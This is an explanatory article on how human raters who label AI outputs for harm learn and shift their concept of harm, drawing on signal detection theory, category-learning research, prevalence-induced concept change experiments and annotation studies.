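# How human raters' concept of harm forms and drifts during annotation work

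## What do harm raters do, and what does it mean for their concept to drift?

Harm raters judge whether a piece of text, usually written by an AI model, is harmful, safe or helpful. AI companies and academic groups hire them, often through outside contractors, and use their judgments to train and test language models. Raters start with an everyday sense of harm, read the client's definition and practice on examples. They then apply the resulting concept of harm to a long run of items, many of which neither the definition nor the examples cover.

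A rater's concept of harm can change during the work. It has drifted if, after some weeks, the rater would call a response harmful that they earlier let pass, and if such changes lean in one direction. The same label in the training data then reflects two different standards. AI companies publish little about raters, so public knowledge of their routine comes mainly from papers that describe particular datasets. Evidence on why judgments shift comes mainly from laboratory psychology and from other labeling jobs, such as content moderation (deciding which posts a social network removes).

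### The work

A rater starts with a guideline, a document that defines the labels and gives examples. The definitions can be short. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a small team sorted model responses into safe and unsafe. Safe responses could contain sensitive terms if the intent was benign, as in educational material, while unsafe ones "provide, encourage, or implicitly support harmful or unsafe actions". Raters must judge for themselves what counts as implicit support. The team members labeled some of the same examples separately and discussed every disagreement, a method that works for a small group of colleagues but much less well for thousands of raters who don't know each other.

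Larger projects rely on training items instead. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, rated and ranked 100 samples with known answers. Each annotator then received an individual report on their errors, and group debriefings covered the edge cases. Prompts on toxic or controversial subjects went only to annotators from one partner institution, NASK, who had extra training in safety auditing.

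After training, raters work through a queue of items, each consisting of a user's prompt and one or more model responses. The client may mix in gold questions, which are items with known answers used to check or correct the raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) names agreement with the designers' own answers as one common way to validate labels. The usual alternative is inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label.

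Clients differ in how closely they guide raters. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their model, InstructGPT, to their own preferences. They screened applicants for agreement with their own labels, with 75% as a soft cutoff, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement. For "helpful" and "harmless", they mostly let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". Anthropic's raters therefore had to work out more of the concept of harm themselves, with less guidance to keep it from drifting.

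### The labels

The simplest label is binary, either harmful or harmless. With a severity score, the rater places the item on a scale. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four experienced annotators scored items from 0, "completely unsafe", to 5, "completely safe". A 2 meant "moderate safety issues or problematic content" and a 3 meant "minor safety concerns or generally acceptable content". The line between 2 and 3 is roughly a harm boundary, and where it falls depends on what a rater takes "minor" to mean.

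Researchers can turn scores into binary labels afterwards, as *Paved with True Intents* (2026) does with a four-point scale. A one-point slip then changes the label only if it crosses the cutoff. Some guidelines tell annotators how to score doubtful items. Annotators for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) put borderline responses in the middle of a ten-point scale, where a check for disagreement could trigger a second review.

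A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 such pairs from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the internet but could not use language models. NVIDIA had filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses beforehand, so the dataset is an example of preference work in general and contains little about harm.

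Harm judgments affect preference pairs indirectly. When one response is more helpful but somewhat riskier, a rater who finds the risk tolerable will prefer it, and a rater who finds it unacceptable will prefer the blander one. If how much risk a rater accepts changes enough, their preference flips, even though nobody has recorded a harm label.

### From labels to a trained model

Coyne describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, people rank possible outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the result to train a reward model, which can score any response. For preference pairs, this training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response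 to the other. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Because the reward model scores far more responses than people ever read, a rater's standard affects many responses that the rater never judged.

AI systems now do part of the judging. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using written principles, and people only choose the principles. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using both human and AI feedback. People compare candidate responses, and Google trains a "Data Reward Model" on those comparisons. Google also uses a Critic, a language model that grades responses against a written rubric and needs no new human data when Google edits the rubric. Gemini models also act as judges in Google's automated attack tests, and staff review the content that its automated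 safety evaluations flag.

People are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs for crowd workers. Drawing on a company risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) counts roughly 50,000 workers and 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so the number of exchanges is not a count of harm labels.

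Human labels also influence the labels that AI annotators produce. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful steps in a model's reasoning, eight people who had passed a screening test labeled a core set of sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled the full set of 56,931, with some of the human labels as examples in its prompt. The mix of labels was almost the same in both sets. This suggests that Claude followed the human labeling closely, but it probably also adopted the eight people's judgments about where one label ends and another begins, whether or not those judgments were sound.

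### Boundary and sensitivity

A rater can flag too many items because they are strict or because they have trouble telling harmful items from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have applied to radar, medical diagnosis and policing, measures strictness and skill separately. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), an account of fairness checks at a large technology company, applies the theory to people who judge whether posts are bullying. They moderate content rather than rate AI outputs, but they make the same kind of decision.

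In this theory, a rater reads an item and accumulates evidence for and against calling it a violation. This evidence combines into a single quantity, the signal, which for harm can be read as apparent severity. The rater flags the item if the signal exceeds their boundary, which psychologists also call the criterion. The theory is a model of how raters behave and does not require them to be able to state their boundary as a number.

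Harmless items do not all look equally harmless, so their signals spread out, and so do the signals of harmful items. The theory gives each group a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for harmless items has its center at 0. The curve for harmful items has its center at d' ("dee-prime"), which measures the rater's sensitivity: the larger d' is, the less the curves overlap. The boundary, t, is a separate number. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

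hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d')

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

where the hit rate is the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the rater flags.

For example, a rater might have a d' of 1.5 and label a batch with a 10% prevalence of harmful items. The boundary starts at 0.75, halfway between the centers of the two curves, and drops to 0.25.

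| Boundary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of all items flagged | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 28% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 40% | 45% | 20% |

In a batch of 1,000 items, a rater using the lower boundary flags about 12 more harmful items and about 157 more harmless ones. The rater has become stricter but tells harmful items from harmless ones as well as before, since d' is still 1.5. If the rater had instead lost sensitivity, with d' falling to 0.75 and the boundary staying at 0.75, the hit rate would drop to 50% and the false-alarm rate would stay at 23%.

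A boundary also implies how much worse the rater considers one kind of error than the other, and *Fairness On The Ground* gives a formula for this ratio. In this batch, a rater with the boundary at 0.75 acts as if missing one harmful item were as bad as flagging nine harmless ones. At 0.25, the ratio is about nineteen to one. Few people would notice this change in themselves, because the obvious cases keep their labels. Only about 17% of the batch switches, the items with signals between 0.25 and 0.75.

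With an expert's labels for comparison, an analyst can invert the formulas to compute t and d' from a rater's error rates. The calculation fails when items form three groups, plainly harmful, plainly harmless and truly ambiguous, because two bell curves cannot represent them. Harm data may well form these groups. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators agreed most on the completely harmful and completely safe prompts, and their disagreements were mostly between neighboring categories.

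### What can pass for drift

Drift is a systematic change over time in how the same rater would label the same item. In its simplest form, the rater's boundary between harmful and harmless moves. The definition is hypothetical because raters seldom see an item twice. Analysts usually see an aggregate figure, such as a rise in the share of items flagged from 28% to 45%. Such figures can change even when every rater's standard stays the same, and individual labels can also be misleading evidence of drift.

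People can contradict themselves without having changed their standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found that one rater had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which they explain by saying that a greeting gives people nothing to have a stable preference about. In signal detection theory, this kind of random inconsistency means that the signal varies randomly while the boundary between harmless and harmful stays fixed. Whereas drift changes most of the affected labels in the same direction, random inconsistency changes about as many from harmless to harmful as from harmful to harmless. The share of items flagged as harmful therefore barely changes over a large batch when the inconsistency is random.

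A change in the mix of items changes the share that a rater flags, even if the rater would label each item the same way as before. In the example, the flagged share also reaches 45% if the boundary stays at 0.75 and the prevalence of harmful items rises from 10% to 41%. Reassignment could have this effect immediately. An annotator who moved from PLLuM's general prompts to the toxic ones would probably flag far more items on the first day. Over time, the new mix may also shift the boundary.

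When a guideline changes, labels change for a legitimate reason. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out several written criteria under which the same content can be judged safe or unsafe. One covers content with explicit, repeated, severe or dominant sensitive expressions, whatever the intent. Another covers only content that gives actionable details of a harmful procedure, and excludes mere requests for them. A violent request with no instructions in it could be unsafe under the first criterion and safe under the second, so a rater who switched labels when the wording changed would be applying the guideline correctly. A new version of a guideline has a date, but the rulings on hard cases that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters by chat in 2022 could change the working guideline gradually, without a new version to mark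 the change.

Turnover can also change how a team labels, even if no rater changes their mind. Raters differ from one another in lasting ways, and in *Paved with True Intents* 27.5% of the prompts received a different binary label when someone annotated them again. Suppose half of a team has its boundary at 0.75 and the other half at 0.25. Together they flag about 37% of the example batch. If the lenient half leaves, the figure rises to 45%.

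Real data don't always separate these explanations. In most of NVIDIA's preference data, judgments clustered around a clear "better" for one response or the other, but in the multilingual part they clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. A different contractor supplied the multilingual annotators, who may have learned to hedge more. The multilingual prompts also came from an older collection and may have been easier, so the responses differed less. The programming prompts came from that same collection, yet the first contractor's annotators gave strong judgments on them, which supports the contractor explanation but doesn't settle it. If the multilingual batch had arrived after the rest, the difference would have looked like raters becoming less confident in their judgments.

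To separate these cases, an analyst needs to know who gave each label and when, and needs some items that the same person judged more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, because both contain identical or closely similar items that one person scored more than once. They note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or the timing data this test needs.

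## How does a rater form a working concept of harm?

Signal detection theory describes where raters draw a line on a scale of apparent severity, but it doesn't explain why one response looks worse to them than another. Research on category learning, or how people learn to sort things into groups, offers three main explanations. A rater might check an item against a rule, compare it with a typical case of harm, or compare it with particular cases they remember. Each explanation implies different possible causes of drift in the rater's concept. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments with shapes, drawings and everyday nouns, so applying it to harm raters takes some inference.

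### Rules

If raters follow rules, they use the guideline as a test. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, call a concept well defined when every member must have certain features and anything with all of those features is a member. Such a guideline might define a response as harmful if it gives usable instructions for injuring someone. Two responses that met the definition would get the same label, however different they looked. The rater's concept would change only if the client rewrote the definition or the rater forgot part of it.

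Few harm guidelines are that complete. The one for *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, for example, left raters to decide what counts as implicit support for harmful actions.

Even people who have a complete rule don't rely on it alone. In *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) gave people rules that sorted drawings perfectly. One rule, which *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) reproduces, made a drawing an "A" if three of its parts had the right shapes, one of them a cross in the center. Participants then saw 12 drawings that fit the rule, three times each, and sorted 96 new ones. Half of the new drawings shared irrelevant details, such as body shape, with some of the 12. Participants missorted only 5% to 9% of the drawings, so they clearly used the rule. But when a drawing fit the rule, they accepted it faster if its irrelevant details also looked familiar.

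Feedback did not remove this effect. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes a computer model that sorts each drawing by the rule or by its memory of the 12 examples, whichever has worked better so far. With feedback after every answer, the model came to use the rule, and familiar details made less difference to its speed. People given the same feedback continued to show the effect. Hahn and colleagues conclude that people do not consciously control the effect.

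In a thesis at McMaster University, Allen gave people an easy rule that was sufficient for sorting pictures of imaginary animals. After practice, they sorted a new animal faster and more accurately if the most similar animal they had already seen belonged to the same category.

The examples that a client adds to a guideline may therefore bias raters as well as clarify the definition. If all the harmful examples concerned guns, raters might flag harmless answers about guns and miss harmful ones about medicines. Familiar details caused few errors in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues, but the rules in those experiments left nothing to judgment. The effect could be larger where a guideline leaves much to the rater's judgment.

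### Prototypes

Many everyday categories have no complete rule for what belongs in them. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of things in six categories, including vehicles, fruit and weapons. Each category had 20 members, from obvious to doubtful. In four of the categories, all 20 members had just one attribute in common, and in the other two they had none. Instead, like relatives, the members had many attributes that only some of them shared. The more attributes a thing shared with the rest of its category, the better an example people considered it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

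The most typical weapons were guns, knives, swords, bombs and hand grenades, which had nine attributes in common. The least typical, which included poison, words and screwdrivers, had none. When Rosch and Mervis told participants the results, the participants generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even though they couldn't name any that held up. Rosch and Mervis call this an illusion and suggest it arises because people think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who writes a definition of harm with only flagrant cases in mind could make the same mistake.

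Rosch and Mervis described how categories are structured but did not explain how people use them. In 1968 the psychologists Posner and Keele had proposed that people form an impression of the average member of a category, or prototype, and judge new items by their distance from it. A rater who worked this way would flag the responses closest to their idea of typical harm, and that idea would drift gradually as new cases shifted the average.

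Raters probably start with a prototype of harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) propose that people judge acts using a mental template, partly innate and partly cultural, in which an agent hurts a vulnerable victim. According to *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the more closely an act matches this template, the more firmly people judge it. If raters use the template, a threat against a named person will stand out. A response that gives careless financial advice has no villain and no visible victim, so it may seem milder than its consequences warrant. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum found an earlier version of the theory appealingly simple but doubted that it could explain several findings about moral judgment.

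Distance from a prototype also helps explain which labels are unstable. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers both times. For intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions.

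Hampton reanalyzed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with typicality along a threshold curve, as you would expect from a rater who has a boundary and some random inconsistency around it. Some items departed from the curve, partly because unfamiliarity affected how typical people found them. A new type of scam might likewise seem a poor example of harm just because the rater hasn't seen it before.

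### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer argued that people can judge new items without using a prototype. In their account, an item brings similar cases to mind, which psychologists call exemplars, and the labels of those cases determine the answer. For a harm rater, the formula is

chance of "harmful" = total similarity to remembered harmful cases ÷ total similarity to all remembered cases

Later versions of the model calculate similarity from distance, which stands for how different two items seem to the rater. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* gives the usual formula:

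similarity = exp(−distance)

Similarity is 1 for identical items, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3, so close cases count for much more than distant ones.

Items can differ in several respects, such as topic, tone and amount of practical detail. Medin and Schaffer assigned each respect a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplied these values. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky noted in 1984 that the exponential formula gives the same result if the distances are added, since exp(−(a + b)) equals exp(−a) times exp(−b). Multiplication lets one large difference outweigh many similarities. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks human in many ways but nobody takes for a person. Similarly, a history of bomb-making and a recipe for a bomb may share most of their vocabulary, but a rater who pays attention to practical detail will find them very different.

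Suppose a rater remembers two harmful cases, at distances of 1 and 2 from a new response, and two benign cases, at distances of 1.5 and 3. The harmful cases have similarities of 0.368 and 0.135 to the response, which add up to 0.503. The benign cases have similarities of 0.223 and 0.050, which add up to 0.273. The chance that the rater calls the response harmful is 0.503 ÷ (0.503 + 0.273), or 65%.

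The client then circulates one more benign example, at a distance of 0.5 from the new response. Its similarity to the response is 0.607, more than the two harmful cases' combined 0.503. The benign total rises to 0.879, and the chance that the rater labels the response harmful falls to 0.503 ÷ 1.383, or 36%. The rater would probably have flagged the response before seeing this example and will now probably let it pass, although the definition of harm hasn't changed.

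A rater who compared the response with prototypes, here the average harmful case and the average benign case, would react less to the new example. Suppose all the cases lie on a single line, with the harmful ones on one side of the response and the benign ones on the other. The harmful average is then 1.5 away from the response and the benign average 2.25 away. The same similarity formula, applied to the two averages, gives a 68% chance of "harmful". The new example brings the benign average to 1.67 away, which lowers the chance only to 54%.

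Medin and Schaffer tested their account in four experiments with geometric forms and simple drawings of faces, and it fit the results better than prototype models did. Psychologists still disagree about whether exemplars are the whole explanation. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, show that memory for cases alone could produce many results that seem to require rules or prototypes. Ashby and Casale argue that people learn rules and similarities with separate mental systems, because experiments can affect one kind of learning without affecting the other. On either view, similarity plays a part in how people learn categories, so the disagreement matters less for raters. Hahn and colleagues' experiments suggest that similarity can also influence people who know the right rule.

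### Why early examples and corrections matter

In the exemplar formula, the influence of a single remembered case depends on its distance from the case being judged, its label and how many other cases the rater remembers.

| Cases the rater remembers | Chance of "harmful" |
|---|---|
| The original two harmful and two benign cases | 65% |
| The original four, plus a benign case at distance 3 | 61% |
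| The original four, plus a benign case at distance 0.5 | 36% |
| The original four, after a trainer corrects the harmful case at distance 1 to benign | 17% |
| Ten cases like each of the original four, plus a benign case at distance 0.5 | 60% |

Correcting a rater's label can have more effect than adding a new example because the corrected case stops counting as evidence for one label, harmful or benign, and starts counting for the other. Early examples matter because the rater has few others to compare with. A benign example that lowers a beginner's chance of calling a new item harmful by 29 percentage points lowers it by only 5 points for a rater who already remembers 40 cases.

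Early labels could also reinforce themselves if raters remember their own decisions as cases. Suppose two raters each have a 36% chance of calling the same response harmful, and by luck one flags it and the other doesn't. If an identical response comes up next, the first rater has a 63% chance of flagging it and the second a 21% chance. Random inconsistency in the first days could therefore become a lasting difference between raters with the same training. This is only a possibility, since Medin and Schaffer did not specify how people store cases as they learn.

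On this account, PLLuM's 100 training samples gave its annotators a shared set of cases, and the individual error reports corrected the cases that each person had stored under the wrong label. The rulings on edge cases that OpenAI gave its raters by chat in 2022 would also have been influential, because edge cases tend to resemble one another and each ruling could have changed the labels of many similar items. However, raters may also recall a recent ruling more easily than an older one.

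Raters who see the same examples may remember different things. According to Medin and Schaffer, people who suspect that color matters may store little about shape. A rater who looks mainly for slurs may likewise remember which words a response contained but not who was speaking. A threat and a quotation in a news report would then seem nearly identical to that rater if they contained the same slur.

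Forgetting has a similar effect. Medin and Schaffer assume that cases become harder to tell apart as memory fades. In a worked example, they calculate that accuracy on a training item would fall from 91% to 63% after a delay. For a rater, this would look more like a loss of sensitivity than a shift of the boundary, because harmful and harmless cases would blur together.

### What image-safety annotators use beyond the guideline

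Evidence from actual safety annotation is much less controlled than these experiments, but it shows what raters take into account. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues at Google recruited 637 men and women from three generations and five ethnic groups through the online platform Prolific. The study used 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of attempts to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Each person rated about 50 images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also choose reasons from a list and write comments.

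In every group, the average score for harm to others was higher than the score for harm to self.

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

The groups differ more in their own reactions than in what they expect of others. Wang and colleagues checked whether the gap between the two was smaller for women because many of the images depicted women. They removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, and the difference between women and men stayed almost the same. The difference between White and other annotators also remained after a similar check on images about race and nationality.

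A rater who is told only to judge whether an item is harmful has to decide whom it might harm. They might start by going by their own reactions and later begin to consider more vulnerable users. Their harm scores would then rise even if they found the items no more disturbing than before. This would count as drift, though it might also be an improvement.

Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but the agreement scores they report are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568). People may agree more about what offends the public than about what offends them personally.

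The annotators left comments on about 17% of their ratings, 5,372 in total. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 commented on more than 20 images each. The comments are therefore better evidence of what annotators considered than of how common each consideration was.

Some annotators considered image quality when judging harm, although the instructions didn't mention it. Some called distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distortion to be "indicative of pain". Another saw a man's slightly distorted face as only a technical flaw and called the image "not harmful at all". Wang and colleagues did not measure how much quality changed the scores. If the effect is large, harm scores could fall as image generators improve, even if the subjects of the images and the raters' views of those subjects stay the same.

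Annotators also judged the prompts, despite instructions to focus on the images. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some seemed to rank harms, so that nudity drew their attention away from violence or stereotypes in the same image. They mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images without any harm label.

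Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o tag annotators' comments for six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, which is related to disgust). It found at least one of these concerns in 24.4% of the comments and 7.0% of the prompts, but none in the instructions. Annotators gave higher harm scores when their comments expressed care, equality or purity. They also disagreed slightly more about images whose comments expressed care or purity.

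The findings on purity are the weakest because GPT-4o was poor at recognizing it. On 5,000 Reddit posts and comments that trained people had labeled, only 31% of its purity tags were correct, and it found only 20% of the true cases. For care, 75% of its tags were correct, but it missed more than half of the true cases.

Wang and colleagues' study shows that people bring their own reasons to a task whose instructions contain no detectable moral language. Wang and colleagues also conclude that guidelines shape how annotators interpret harm, but their study cannot establish this because they did not compare different guidelines. It also can't determine whether people's reasons come from rules, prototypes or remembered cases, because people can explain a judgment without knowing what produced it.

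### Why "helpful" is harder

Harm has a natural lower end because many responses do no harm at all. Helpfulness has no comparable starting point, since almost any relevant answer helps a little and almost any answer could help more. A rater who has to sort responses into helpful and unhelpful must therefore choose a cutoff without an obvious place to put it.

"Helpful" also has no single opposite. An unhelpful answer may be wrong, evasive, too long or about something else. Rosch and Mervis had a similar problem with broad categories such as furniture. When they asked people what a thing might be if it wasn't furniture, the answers were too inconsistent to use. Without a clear contrast, a rater has fewer ways to learn where the category ends.

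"Helpful" also has several meanings. A helpful response might be accurate, complete, brief or easy to follow. It might do exactly what the user asked or address what the user seems to need. A beginner and an expert can need opposite things from the same answer. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were free to interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, so they had to weigh these qualities themselves.

With preference pairs, a rater doesn't need a cutoff, because they decide only which response is better, but they still have to weigh one quality against another. Suppose a rater gives response A 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and response B 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight, the rater prefers A, by 0.68 to 0.66. If that weight later slips to 60%, the same rater, with the same scores, prefers B, by 0.68 to 0.64.

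## Does the boundary move when harmful items become rarer?

Raters may see fewer harmful items because a developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, or because a client has moved them from attack tests to everyday questions. If their boundary between harmless and harmful stays in place, they will flag fewer items. Experiments show that the boundary often moves, and that the direction depends largely on feedback. People who never learn whether their answers were right tend to widen a category as its members become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. People who get feedback after every answer tend to narrow the category and miss more of the rare cases, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

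The participants in these experiments judged dots, shapes, faces, research proposals and medical images. None judged AI outputs, so any conclusion about harm raters is an inference.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments with students at Harvard University. In the first, 21 students judged 1,000 dots whose colors ranged from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The students got no feedback on their answers.

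For one group of students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 trials, fell in steps over the next 150 and stayed at 6% for the last 650. The first group treated each color the same way at the end as at the beginning, but the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

Four more experiments with dots tested whether this widening depended on details of the procedure.

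| Variant | Students | What the researchers changed | Result when prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 39 | They told students that blue dots would become less common | "Blue" widened |
| Instruction and payment | 91 | They asked some students to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of these a prize for consistency | "Blue" widened with or without the instruction and the prize |
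| Sudden drop | 37 | For some students, prevalence fell from 50% to 6% in one step | "Blue" widened about as much as after a gradual fall |
| Reversal | 22 | Prevalence rose from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |

The prize of $10 for each of the five most consistent students may have helped a little. In Levari and colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient for the effect was about 22 without an instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the prize. These coefficients combine color, time and group, so they don't directly measure distance along the color range. But they aren't evidence that asking people to be consistent is enough to keep them consistent.

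In their sixth experiment, Levari and colleagues showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces that other people had rated from not very threatening to very threatening. For half of the students, the share of faces from the threatening end fell from 50% to 6%. These students came to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless, while the judgments of students who saw a steady mix did not change.

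The last experiment is the closest to harm rating, because participants read texts and decided whether what they described was acceptable. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to imagine that they sat on a research ethics board and to approve or reject 240 short proposals. They sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using scores that online raters had given beforehand. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would in fact cause itching. In an unethical one, they would have people lick frozen feces.

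At first, each kind made up a third of the proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals then fell in steps to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48. The share stayed at a third for the other students, who were as likely to reject ambiguous proposals at the end as at the beginning.

Levari and colleagues found that people's labels changed in one direction, which is drift, but they did not separately measure how well people could still tell the two kinds apart. They did not calculate sensitivity or the position of the boundary. Both calculations need correct answers, and they argue that whether a face is threatening or a proposal acceptable has no objectively correct answer.

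### How large and how reliable is the widening?

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dot and proposal experiments with 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over. One of their dots lay about a third of the way from purple to blue. The table shows how many people called it blue when blue dots were becoming rare.

| Group | First 200 trials | Last 200 trials |
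|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 19% | 73% |
| Older adults | 30% | 58% |

Most younger adults therefore reversed their judgment of this dot within a single session. Devine and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and its shift is probably larger than typical, because judgments of dots near either end of the range have less room to change. For a harm rater, the equivalent would be a borderline response, such as a slightly careless answer about medication, rather than an obvious threat or a cooking recipe.

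In the proposal task, the widening was statistically significant among the younger adults but not among the older ones. Older people may still be susceptible, since only about 30 older adults saw unethical proposals become rare, and the same age group did change its judgments of the dots. Devine and colleagues suggest that older people's tendency to repeat earlier answers may have kept their concept of blue steadier.

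Speed may also affect how much judgments drift. Older adults took about 0.2 seconds longer than younger ones to judge a dot and 2.4 seconds longer to judge a proposal. Devine and colleagues note that in the original experiments, too, the effect was smallest for proposals, which were about five seconds apart, while the dots were less than a second apart. Earlier items may matter less after a longer gap, or people who take more care may be able to resist the effect. Under either explanation, harm raters who read two long responses before each decision may drift less than students who judge a dot every second.

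Other tests of the effect have had mixed results. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people's concept of mental illness widened slightly as recognizable symptoms became rarer. This is useful evidence for harm rating because mental illness, like harm, has disputed boundaries and moral weight.

In an experiment with 419 women, participants who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call average bodies overweight. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which replicates published psychology experiments, repeated this one with 201 people and found a much smaller effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking doesn't treat this as strong evidence against the effect, because the experiment rarely showed the bodies that people found hardest to classify. With so few borderline cases, it also needed more participants than either team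 had realized.

At least one attempt to replicate the original dot experiment has also failed. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that invites researchers to repeat the work, Lukas Röseler wrote that he had reproduced the published analysis from the original data. A student he supervised then reran the experiment with online participants and did not find the effect. The comment gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves. At least one larger online experiment did find the widening, and it also helped explain why earlier research had found the opposite.

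### The opposite result

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often overlook rare targets. In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. When only 2% of bags contained a weapon instead of 50%, participants missed a considerably larger share of the weapons. Wolfe and co-authors later found this low-prevalence effect among radiologists and airport screeners.

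Wolfe and David Levari, the lead researcher on the dot experiments, then worked together, with three co-authors, to find out why their results conflicted. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), they showed dots to 60 people online and kept the data from 51. Each person judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both series, half of the first 200 dots were blue, then the share fell to 10% without warning.

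Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue after blue dots became rarer, as in Levari's experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots of every color blue, as in Wolfe's. The change with feedback also seems stronger. In a pilot experiment, its standardized effect size was 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the widening without feedback.

To give feedback, Lyu and colleagues had to decide which dots were blue, and they put the dividing line in the middle of the range. This also let them measure sensitivity and the boundary separately. Sensitivity stayed about the same, while the boundary rose with feedback and fell without it. In terms of harm, people became more lenient with feedback and stricter without it, but remained about as good at telling the two kinds of item apart. (Psychologists call a higher boundary "conservative", which can confuse, since a harm rater with a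 high boundary lets more things pass.)

Feedback also reduced the differences between people by moving them all toward the researchers' dividing line. Without it, each person could define blue as they liked, and their boundaries varied widely. Gold questions with feedback might likewise reduce the differences between raters while making the whole group more lenient when harm is rare.

A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Participants first read definitions of the two kinds of shape and saw examples, much as harm raters read a guideline. The boundary still moved after rounded shapes became rare. People with feedback identified fewer shapes as rounded, while people who began without feedback identified more.

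The order of the two series mattered, however. People who began with feedback kept the high boundary they had reached by the end of that series. In the later series without feedback, their concept of a rounded shape didn't widen as rounded shapes became rare.

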